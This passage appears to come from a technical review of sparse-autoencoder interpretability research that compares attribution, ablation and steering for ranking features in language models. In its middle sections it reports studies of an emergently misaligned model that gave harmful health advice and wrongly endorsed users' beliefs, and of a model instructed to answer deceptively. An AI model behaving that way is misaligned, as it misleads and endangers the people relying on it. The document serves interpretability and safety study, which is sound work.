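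This kind of error is likely with SAE features because they are rarely active. The average slope comes mostly from prompts where the feature is absent, and removing it from those prompts has no effect.

Guo and colleagues measured both terms in four language models, with one SAE for each model. Their prompts cover eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. The output is the log-probability of the answer, measured in standard deviations for that task. Each estimate covers one feature on one task. The covariance was larger than the first term for 52% of the estimates in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma 2 2B, 39% in Gemma 2 9B and 17% in Llama 3.1 8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of cases, respectively.

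However, many of the individual covariances are uncertain. In Gemma 2 9B, only 58 of 447 were clearly different from zero by the paper's statistical test, compared with 24 of 46 in GPT-2. An analyst can avoid the problem by multiplying activation and slope on each prompt before averaging, which takes no extra runs of the model.

### Predicting what happens when one feature is removed

The same researchers then removed single features and compared the results with two predictions. The first was ordinary attribution, with the slope calculated separately for each prompt. The second used no gradients and relied on a fitted straight line, which they call a probe. For groups of prompts with the same answer and length, the probe relates the answer's log-probability to how far the vector at the final token points along the feature's decoder vector. They multiplied its slope by the change that ablation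 makes at the final token to predict the effect on the answer.

The table shows how well each prediction matched the measured effects. Each ablation covers one feature on one prompt, and the percentages leave out ablations that had no effect.

| Model | Ablations | Correct sign, attribution | Correct sign, probe | Correlation, attribution | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
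| Gemma 2 2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe gets less than half the signs right, which is worse than random guessing, because it reads only the final token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change. Guo and colleagues count that as wrong, so a low percentage can reflect missing predictions as well as incorrect ones.

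Probes that average over all positions are a fairer comparison, since almost none of them miss the ablation entirely. Their sign still differed from that of attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe. The probes were compared with attribution rather than with measured effects, but the table suggests that the sign of attribution is usually correct.

In the two Gemma models, attribution had the right sign more than 90% of the time, but its correlation with the measured effect was only about 0.6. A few large errors can greatly lower this kind of correlation, so the typical estimate may be better than one would expect from 0.6. But an analyst usually cares most about the features with the largest effects, and for these models it would be unwise to trust the exact order of an attribution ranking without ablating the top candidates.

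In every model, the average slope did worse than each prompt's own slope. It raised the average error from 0.026 to 0.054 in GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama. The differences were smaller in the Gemma models, where both versions had average errors of around 0.1.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing a strongly active feature raised this to 0.353, and removing a less active one raised it to 0.403, so both features had been lowering the probability. The first feature had contributed about four times as much to the model's internal vectors, measured by length, but had only about a fourteenth of the effect on the probability. Attribution predicted both effects closely, while a method that looks for features related to the answer had ranked the first feature 1st and the second 23rd. The researchers chose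 this example afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to do better on the task, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

They also selected sets of up to ten features on one group of prompts and removed each set on another. In all 28 combinations of model and task, removing the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than removing those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the slope of the probe. Attribution's sets also had larger effects than those chosen by FDFI, the method that had ranked the features for "Turkish", in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage could be due to the choice of tasks. FDFI uses only activations and outputs, though in a more elaborate way than a simple correlation.

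FDFI had also selected the features in the table, so the results apply to features that already showed some relation to the answer. Attribution might be more or less accurate for features picked at random.

### What activations alone can't reveal

More data would not necessarily fix the probe. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two numbers inside a model are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Fitting a line between the first number and the output gives a slope of exactly 1, but changing the first number alone does not affect the output.

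No collection of ordinary prompts can expose the mistake, because the two numbers always match on such prompts. The paper's general result is that the observed activations and outputs are compatible with any effect, positive or negative, if the ablation moves the vector in a direction in which the prompts never vary. In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical change along a single feature's direction lay outside the directions in which the prompts in a group differed. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so this finding describes the analysts' data more than the general behavior of language models.

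A gradient comes from the model's calculation, so it gives the slope in every direction, including those that no prompt in the sample covers.

When gradients are available, the difference between a probe's prediction and attribution can be split into three parts. The first arises because the output does not follow a straight line across prompts, and the second because other features, or the same feature at other positions, change together with the one the probe reads. The third is the covariance from the formula above. The first two made up 89% to 98% of the summed sizes of the three. The covariance therefore explains little of the probe's failure, although it matters a great deal for calculating an average attribution.

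### SHAP scores for a sentiment probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about attribution. SHAP is a family of methods that divide credit on the same principle as the Shapley–Shubik method. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested it on GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

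In the first half of the study, the researchers trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a review's label from the features active at its last token. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation to explain each probe's output. The reference value was each feature's average activation over 100 training sentences. In the second half, they changed features inside GPT-2 itself and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

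SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation give identical scores for a linear probe, so they can be compared only on the neural network. There, their rankings of 116 features by importance agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. The scores agreed much less with GPT-2's response. When the researchers slightly strengthened each of the 116 features at the last token, the rank correlation between a feature's score and the size of the change was 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times activation. None of the correlations with the direction of the change was clearly different from zero.

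Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right, because they use the same probe, data and reference value and will share any mistake that comes from these.

The study is much less informative about next-token attribution, because its scores describe how the probe predicts a human label, while its interventions measure how GPT-2 chooses between two words. A feature could help the probe recognise a negative review without affecting whether GPT-2 prefers "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, to find out whether a feature matters to the language model and not just to the probe. A test of next-token attribution would have to take the gradient of the same logit difference that the interventions measure. Guo and colleagues used a single output for both scores and interventions, which probably explains much of why their results look so much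 better.

The scores can also have the wrong sign. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation on the 2,000 test sentences and on the 100 reference sentences. Both groups come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 makes the probe's output more positive whenever it is active, but if its average activation is 0.50 on the test sentences and 0.53 on the reference sentences, its average score is −0.06. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their rank correlation with the direction of GPT-2's response was 0.41.

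### How much attribution adds to activation

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ablated features on 100 individual sentences, which is a more direct test of whether to use activation or attribution. For each sentence, they combined the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores on that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores over all sentences. They then checked which score better predicted the size of each feature's ablation effect.

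| Probe and features compared | Score for that sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The score for the individual sentence does far better than the average score when inactive features are included, mostly because it reflects which features are active, which the activations alone would show. Many features with high average scores are inactive on any given sentence, and ablating them has no effect by definition. Among active features, the advantage disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the neural network.

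Some correlation between the sentence's SHAP scores and the ablation effects remained when the researchers kept all the candidates and adjusted statistically for the strength of each activation. It was 0.18 for the linear probe and 0.15 for the neural network. Attribution therefore added a little information beyond activation, even though it explained the wrong output in this study.

The scores for individual sentences also predicted the direction of an effect better than the average scores did, including among active features. But their correlations with the direction were only 0.14 and 0.09. The gap is wide mainly because the average scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, and they are a weak baseline because their signs depend partly on chance.

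This control would be useful in other studies. Including inactive features in a comparison inflates the agreement between attribution and ablation, because attribution from a zero reference and ablation both give exactly zero for these features. Ranking the active features on a prompt is a harder test of attribution.

The answer may also depend on how the dictionary was trained. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict the features of the next layer. They start at the last layer, whose features are trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and work backwards. They report that, in eight language models, most of the causal importance lies in features with high activations. One would hope for this result because their method, unlike ordinary SAE training, trains features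 to carry information about the output.

### Sentiment words that appear or disappear

With ordinary reviews, nobody knows in advance which features should matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore made small edits with an expected effect. They deleted the only emotional word in a sentence or added a short clause with such a word to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions.

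The researchers then tested whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen feature that changed gets a higher SHAP score than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for added words and 0.520 for deleted ones.

Their explanation is that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Another likely reason is that attribution can miss a feature that the deletion turned off. The feature that responded to the emotional word is probably inactive after the deletion. Its score is then the slope times the small gap between zero and the feature's average, even if losing that feature changed the prediction. Ablation on the edited sentence can't find it either, because there is nothing left to remove.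 An analyst would have to put the feature back, or use its activation on the original sentence as the reference value.

### Massive activations and rankings by ablation

All these studies treat the ablation effect as the right answer. But Delisle and Tan showed that a ranking by ablation can be misleading when a model has massive activations, a few extremely large values that make its vectors vary mostly along one direction.

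Their main measure, top-50 sharing, is the percentage of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects that have a match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point. Two features match if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The measure uses no gradients and doesn't compare attribution with ablation.

Top-50 sharing was 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 38% in Llama 3.1 70B and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 87% and 92% in two Gemma 2 models where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. Across the ten models, top-50 sharing correlated at −0.93 with the share of variance that direction accounts for.

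The broken cancellation described earlier can occur with two features whose decoder vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first entry lies along the dominant direction. If both have an activation of 5, they add up to (8, 0) because their second entries cancel. Removing the second feature leaves (4, 3), so the model receives a strong signal of 3 in a direction where it had none. Another training run could build the same (8, 0) from different pairs of features or from a single feature.

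Delisle and Tan tested whether the damage comes from losing the cancellation or from losing part of the dominant direction. Removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in the four models they tested. In each dictionary, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of the total, jointly rebuild the dominant direction. Their share of the total ablation effect was up to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

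Leaving out the features that point even slightly along the dominant direction solves much of the problem without new training. The 50 most important remaining features had matches in 77.5% to 96% of cases. In GPT-2, their average effect was about a seventh that of the original top 50.

The result also depends on what replaces the feature's activation. In GPT-2, top-50 overlap was only 4% when random values from the feature's own range replaced its activation at every token. Overlap was 83% when nonzero values from that range replaced the activation only at tokens where the feature was already active. In Pythia-1.4B, this more limited replacement gave 27.5%. Analysts who ablate the same features may therefore get very different rankings if they use different replacements.

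Attribution doesn't avoid this problem, because if it accurately estimates the effect of setting one of these features to zero, it will give the feature a high score for the same reason. Good agreement between attribution and ablation means that the estimate is accurate, but the feature may still be an accident of one training run. Guo and colleagues left the first token out of all their ablations, which probably avoids much of the problem in models whose massive activations occur mainly there. Excluding the first position lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

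### Later layers that compensate

Whatever dictionary is used, ablation can also understate a feature's contribution, because later layers may partly compensate for the feature's removal. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a logit difference and, once it is removed, a later attention head adds 2 more than before. The ablation effect is then only 1. This is the correct effect of removing the feature, but it is less than the 3 that the feature contributed in the original run.

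*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little copied the name instead, an effect known as self-repair.

In self-repair, a backup may do almost nothing until the original is removed, whereas two duplicate features in one layer both contribute from the start. The backup's activation, attribution and ablation effect can all be close to zero on the unaltered prompt, so none of these scores would reveal it.

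The normalisation before each layer, and again before the logits, can compensate for a removed feature even without a backup. As a simplified example, suppose the vector has two entries, 3 and 4, the feature supplies the 3, and the output is the sum of the entries after normalisation. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8, so the output is 1.4. Removing the feature leaves a vector of length 4, so the other entry becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8. The output falls by only 0.4, although the feature supplied 0.6 of it.

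In this example, the feature's attribution score is 0.6 if the length is treated as fixed, as it is in attribution graphs. If the gradient passes through the rescaling, the slope is 0.032 and the score is a third value, 0.096, far below the other two.

| Method | Score for the feature |
|---|---|
| Contribution with the length held fixed | 0.6 |
| Ablation | 0.4 |
| Activation times full gradient | 0.096 |

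The last row shows that ordinary attribution takes compensation into account. Its gradient includes all of the later layers' responses to a very small change, and here it overestimates how much they will compensate for a large one. If a backup switches on only after most of the feature has been removed, attribution underestimates the compensation instead. A small change triggers no response, so the attribution score is close to the full contribution of 3, while ablation gives 1. In such a case, disagreement with ablation doesn't mean that the attribution score is a wrong measure of the feature's contribution.

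Syed and colleagues found curves that rise quickly and then level off. This shape would fit this kind of late compensation and simple saturation equally well, and the two are hard to tell apart from the output alone.

A researcher can separate a feature's direct effect from the later layers' response by ablating the feature twice, once with the later layers free to respond and once with their attention patterns, normalisation and outputs held at their values from the original run. The second ablation measures the feature's direct contribution to the logits, and the difference between the two measures the later layers' response. Part of that response is the loss of useful steps that depended on the feature, which increases the effect of the free ablation, and part is repair, which reduces it. To find out how much of each there is, the researcher has to check which later components changed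 and whether they moved towards the original answer or away from it. When Ameisen and colleagues compared attribution graphs with ablation, they froze only the attention patterns, so their measured effects exclude repair by heads that shift their attention but may include repair by MLP layers.

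## Experiments that select features by each score and change behaviour

A score can predict the effect of removing one feature and still be a poor guide to changing what a model writes. To test this, researchers choose one set of features by activation and another of the same size by attribution or gradient. They apply the same intervention to both sets and compare how much the model's behaviour changes. They also apply it to a random set, to measure how much the intervention disturbs the model regardless of which features it affects.

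The comparison is fair only if both scores are computed on the same texts and the features selected by each score get the same intervention. Several of the best-known experiments don't meet these conditions.

### Removing features from a question-answering model

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the cleanest comparisons, because its two scores differ only in whether they use the gradient. The activation score is a feature's average activation over the tokens of the prompt. The attribution score, GradSAE, multiplies each activation by the gradient of the model's answer before averaging. The experiments used questions about short passages, the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B, and an SAE for its ninth layer.

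The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. In the first test, they set the top features for each question to zero at every token.

The second test used pairs of questions about the same passage. The researchers removed the top features for the first question and inserted the top features for the second, at the activations they had when the prompt contained the second question. They then counted how often the model answered the second question, although the prompt still contained the first.

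| Features changed | Still correct, chosen by activation | Still correct, chosen by attribution | Switched answer, chosen by activation | Switched answer, chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

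Removing ten features chosen by attribution caused about six times as many errors as removing ten chosen by activation. The gap narrowed for the largest sets, presumably because the two methods then selected many of the same features. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the features ranked lowest by either score were removed.

Shu and colleagues did not add the reconstruction error back after changing the features, so the later layers received an imperfect copy of the vector. This error can't explain the results, because every answer stayed correct when they removed only the lowest-ranked feature.

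Selecting features by attribution also worked better in the second test, but the best set switched the answer for only 8% of questions. Inserting more features made the result worse, which the researchers explained by the output becoming less coherent. Disrupting an answer is probably much easier than producing a specific different one, because the rest of the vector must also fit the new answer.

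### Two case studies at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for the causes of unwanted behaviour rather than of correct answers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, had taught their first model to give inaccurate health information. The model then behaved badly on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The researchers collected 35 pairs of completions in which this model wrote a harmful completion on one attempt and an acceptable one on another attempt at the same prompt. They ranked the features by their average difference in attribution between the two completions and kept the top 100. They typically use an SAE with two million features, so this is about one feature in 20,000.

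Many of these features promote words obviously related to misalignment, such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". To test them, the researchers subtracted each feature in the misaligned model and added it in a separate model that was not misaligned. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

For comparison, they steered with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and the aligned one. The attribution set contained more features that could reduce misalignment in the misaligned model or cause it in the aligned one, and its average effect was larger.

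The second case study used 148 pairs of completions and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The attribution set again contained more effective features and had a larger average effect in both directions.

These results don't simply follow from how the researchers calculated attribution, because the scores estimate what made particular existing completions more probable, whereas GPT-5 graded completions that the models wrote afterwards. Half of the tests also used a different model from the one that supplied the scores.

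### A feature with three descriptions

The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both case studies. Of the features in the two sets, it was also the most effective at steering a model towards either behaviour. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, although that name would be hard to guess from the texts that activate it.

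| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Texts with the highest activation | Long political arguments about policy, government and ideology |
| Words its decoder vector promotes | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt", "evil" |
| Text the model writes under steering | Aggressive and inflammatory writing, often with violent rhetoric |

GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of the activating texts and the steered completions. The three descriptions are compatible, since political argument on the web is often angry. But an analyst with only the first description would probably call this a politics feature and might see no reason to connect it with bad health advice or flattery. The other two descriptions make the connection plausible.

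Two behaviours may have different causes even if steering with one feature can produce both. A feature that makes a model more extreme could increase many kinds of bad behaviour, much as alcohol can lead to both arguments and careless driving.

### The difference between the two OpenAI rankings

The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two completions by one model. Fine-tuning can change many features unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as features for medical vocabulary. An activation ranking between models will include these features, whereas two completions of the same prompt differ mainly in the behaviour. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the better-matched texts.

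Ranking features by the difference in activation between the paired completions wouldn't solve this problem on the tokens that the researchers scored. They calculated attribution on the prompt, which is identical for both completions. Activations on the prompt don't depend on later text, so the difference would be zero for all two million features.

A fairer test could compare activations on the tokens of the completions, or compare attribution between the two models, so that both rankings use the same contrast. The study is good evidence that the complete procedure finds useful features, but weaker evidence that attribution is the reason. The question-answering experiment doesn't have this problem, but its task is much simpler.

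Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which would change more features. This is plausible, but it counts against comparing models by activation and doesn't show how well activation would do on matched texts.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggest why strongly active features often steer badly. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

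Their two scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that also appear in this list. A feature that is active on "hair" and promotes "hair" would have a high input score.

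For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," by ten times the largest activation there. They then look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If $r$ is its rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ its probability, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

before and after the change. The output score is the increase in $P$. The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

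Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low for features in between.

| Feature's top token | Layer | Input score | Output score | Effect of strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
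| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | Repeats "hair" |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |

At a moderate strength, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The "primary" feature had no recognisable effect until the output broke down. It seems to carry the information that the last word was "primary" to later layers, so the model continues with "school". The "contact" feature appears to work the same way, even though it also has a fairly high output score. Features with high scores on both measures are rare, and this example suggests they may not be ideal for steering either.

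This split is possible because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates.

### How much selection improves steering

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score picks better features for steering. When they steered with all the features, the model used about 0.5 to 0.6 words from a feature's list per generated text. When they kept only features that scored at least 0.9, it used 1.1 to 1.4. Random sets of the same number of features gave no clear improvement. Selecting by score also helped when they considered only later layers, so the score does more than identify which layers to steer.

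This test favours the output score, because both the score and the measure of success count words from the same list. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent of the output score. A language model grades each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the intended concept, fluency and how well it follows the instruction. The three grades are combined into a final score, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

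The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench for SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B, comparing their selected features with the benchmark's original scores. Their own rerun without selection already beat those scores, so the gain from selection alone is smaller.

| Layer | Original AxBench score | Rerun without selection | Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | Gain over the rerun |
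|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 86% |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 21% |

Selection also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, while the benchmark's averages for other methods include every concept, so the comparison favours selection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, roughly twice the best result with selected features.

A later comparison was less favourable to the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an automated system that describes features by examining both what activates them and what steering with them produces. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a language model used these descriptions to decide which features to keep. Averaged over different shares of features kept, the results were 23.2% better than without selection and 30.5% better than when selecting by the output score. These figures imply that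 selecting by the output score did about 6% worse than no selection.

The benefit of the output score may therefore depend on the model, the layer and how many features an analyst discards. The newer result also suggests that input-side evidence is useful when combined with evidence about the output.

The output score ignores how active the feature is on any particular text, so it isn't an attribution score and is closer to a gradient. In tests by Guo and colleagues, estimates from gradients closely matched the effects of small steering steps and identified the most effective candidate feature more often than scores based on activations and outputs did.

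### Clear descriptions and good steering

Analysts often prefer features with clear descriptions, which usually come from the texts that activate those features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether this preference leads to better steering. They trained 90 SAEs for three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

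A language model wrote descriptions of each SAE's features, and the SAE's interpretability score was how accurately those descriptions predicted which new texts would activate the features. The steering score came from AxBench's grading method.

Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

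The relationship was strongest (coefficient 0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had around 50 active features per token. For SAEs with around 520 active features, the coefficient was −0.22, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so that negative value could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting features by how much strengthening each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This criterion uses neither the feature's description nor the texts that activate it. After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero.

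According to the paper's abstract, the new criterion improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score. This number is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over SAEs without feature selection. Compared directly with the output score, the new criterion improved steering by 41% in Gemma 2 2B, 37% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 13% in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best one, which probably makes the criterion look better than it would in ordinary use.

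The study shows that an analyst can't rely on interpretability scores to choose an SAE for steering. It compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether clearly described features steer better than obscure ones in the same dictionary.

### Stronger effects on other concepts

A feature that strongly affects the intended behaviour may also affect other behaviours. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using artificial sentences with known labels for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area.

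For each concept, researchers chose the feature whose activation correlated most with the concept's label. They set that feature to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They then repeated the experiment with the feature that had the highest attribution, calculated as the gradient of a probe's score with respect to the feature's activation, multiplied by that activation.

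Features chosen by attribution generally had much larger effects but were slightly less selective, meaning that more of their effect fell on other concepts. Mueller and colleagues point out that attribution selects features for a large effect on the chosen output, without penalising effects on anything else.

Selectivity was already poor for features chosen by activation. The researchers measured it by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. In Gemma, the average for ordinary ReLU SAEs was 0.25 to 0.29, so the unintended effects added up to about four times the intended one. Each feature's activation usually tracked only one concept, so an analyst who looked only at activations would have expected steering to be much more selective.

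Ranking by gradient alone may cause a different problem by selecting features that are largely absent from the input. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives this explanation for its results from steering a vision model with features chosen by gradient or by attribution. Features chosen by gradient had a larger effect at low steering strengths but reached their limit sooner. Those chosen by attribution became increasingly selective as the number of features grew.

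This result qualifies Dupre la Tour and Mossing's advice to use gradients to find features for steering, because adding many directions that don't fit the input may disturb the model in other ways. The experiment used images, so the same trade-off may not hold for text.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

Researchers have long distinguished between information that a probe can decode from a model's vectors and information that the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether models use the decodable information with amnesic probing, which removes that information and checks whether the model does worse at its task. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model's performance depends on the information.

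In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to SAE features. They told the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, then gave it factual statements and had it reply "True" or "False". A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by probe alignment and by gradient sensitivity. Probe alignment is the absolute value of the dot product between the feature's decoder vector and the probe's direction. Gradient sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Neither ranking uses the feature's activation.

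Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Gradient sensitivity had almost no correlation with average activation (0.07), so on this task a feature's activity was a very poor guide to how sensitive the output was to it.

Next, the researchers removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped from "True" to "False" or vice versa. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features found only in the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

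The 27% came from a set of 54 shared features. With 16 shared features, the rate was 13%, which better indicates how much each type of feature matters. The gap also narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and 28 probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

A separate comparison used five sets of 16 features each, averaged over five runs.

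| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| Probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 5% |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 16% |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 6% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Features chosen by probe alignment alone flipped 6.1% of answers, and taking activation into account raised this to 17.6%. To account for activation, the researchers trained a small set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few active features as possible. The resulting set flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction from the vector, which flipped 18.1%.

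For a linear probe, a feature's activation times its alignment is exactly its attribution to the probe's score. The most effective set was therefore chosen by a kind of attribution, but to the probe's output instead of the model's. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test a set chosen by activation times gradient for the model's answer. That would have been the natural comparison for next-token attribution, and it might have done better than either factor alone.

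The set chosen by gradient may have done badly because some of its features were inactive on most statements. The ranking also doesn't distinguish features that raise the probability of "True" from those that lower it, so the effects of features in the same set may partly cancel out.

The probe-aligned features had little effect on the model's answer, even though they were clearly active and the probe relied on them. Removing them took away 13.9% of the vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features. A ranking by activation could therefore have put the probe-aligned features near the top.

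In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model honest. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not the statement is true.

All the main results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary. The flips are good evidence that the shared features influence this choice between two words, but they provide little evidence about deception in general.

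### What a feature can do and what it did

Successful steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it did on the original text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing made an aligned model misbehave by adding the provocative feature, but this did not show that the feature had caused the misaligned model's harmful completions.

Subtracting a feature from the misaligned model comes closer to the original question, but it can also mislead. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the researcher subtracts 5 times its decoder vector. The first unit removes what the feature contributed, and the other four push the model in the opposite direction. Any drop in misalignment may be due entirely to that push.

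The reverse mistake is to dismiss a feature because it steers poorly. The "primary" feature in Gemma has almost no effect on the words it appears to represent, so it would fail a steering test. But on a prompt that ends with "primary", it may well help the model predict "school", since strong enough steering on it produces that word. Its attribution for "school" could then be high even though its output score is close to zero.

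The evidence that the provocative feature contributed to the original completions comes mainly from its attribution, which is an estimate. One could check this estimate by resetting the feature to its average on the original prompts and measuring how much less probable the harmful completions become compared with the acceptable ones. Doing this for the top 100 features and the 70 completions in the first case study would take only about 7,000 runs.

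## Evidence on why an active feature may not affect the next token

Ablation can show that even a strongly active feature had almost no effect on the next token. The feature may instead store information that the model will need several words later. The main stage of training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, but it does so at every token of a text, so information stored at one word can improve later predictions. Other features change where the model attends, or affect words that the feature's name would not lead an analyst to check.

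### Features that help with later tokens

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces such features to the training signal. It calls a feature useless for a given token if a perfect predictor of that token would not need it.

During training, the error in each prediction produces a gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change. For the vector at any one position and layer, this gradient has three parts, which add up exactly to the whole:

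- **Direct learning** favours features that improve the prediction of the very next token.
- **Pre-caching** favours features that improve later predictions, because later positions can attend to this one. For example, a model that reads an opening bracket may record that a closing one is due, although the next word hardly depends on it.
- **Circuit sharing** doesn't pass through this vector at all. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature is useful elsewhere, the model tends to calculate it here too.

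Unlike a pre-cached feature, which is useful later in the text, a feature that is present at a position only through circuit sharing may not help predict the next token or any later one.

To test the role of pre-caching, the researchers trained small models with that part of the gradient blocked. In one artificial task, each sequence began with ten random tokens, and the rest came from whichever tokens had most often followed "A" among those ten. A two-layer model can solve this by recording at each of the first ten positions whether the preceding token was "A", which doesn't help it predict the random token that comes next. Ordinary models correctly predicted the first token after the random part 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 76% for models without pre-caching.

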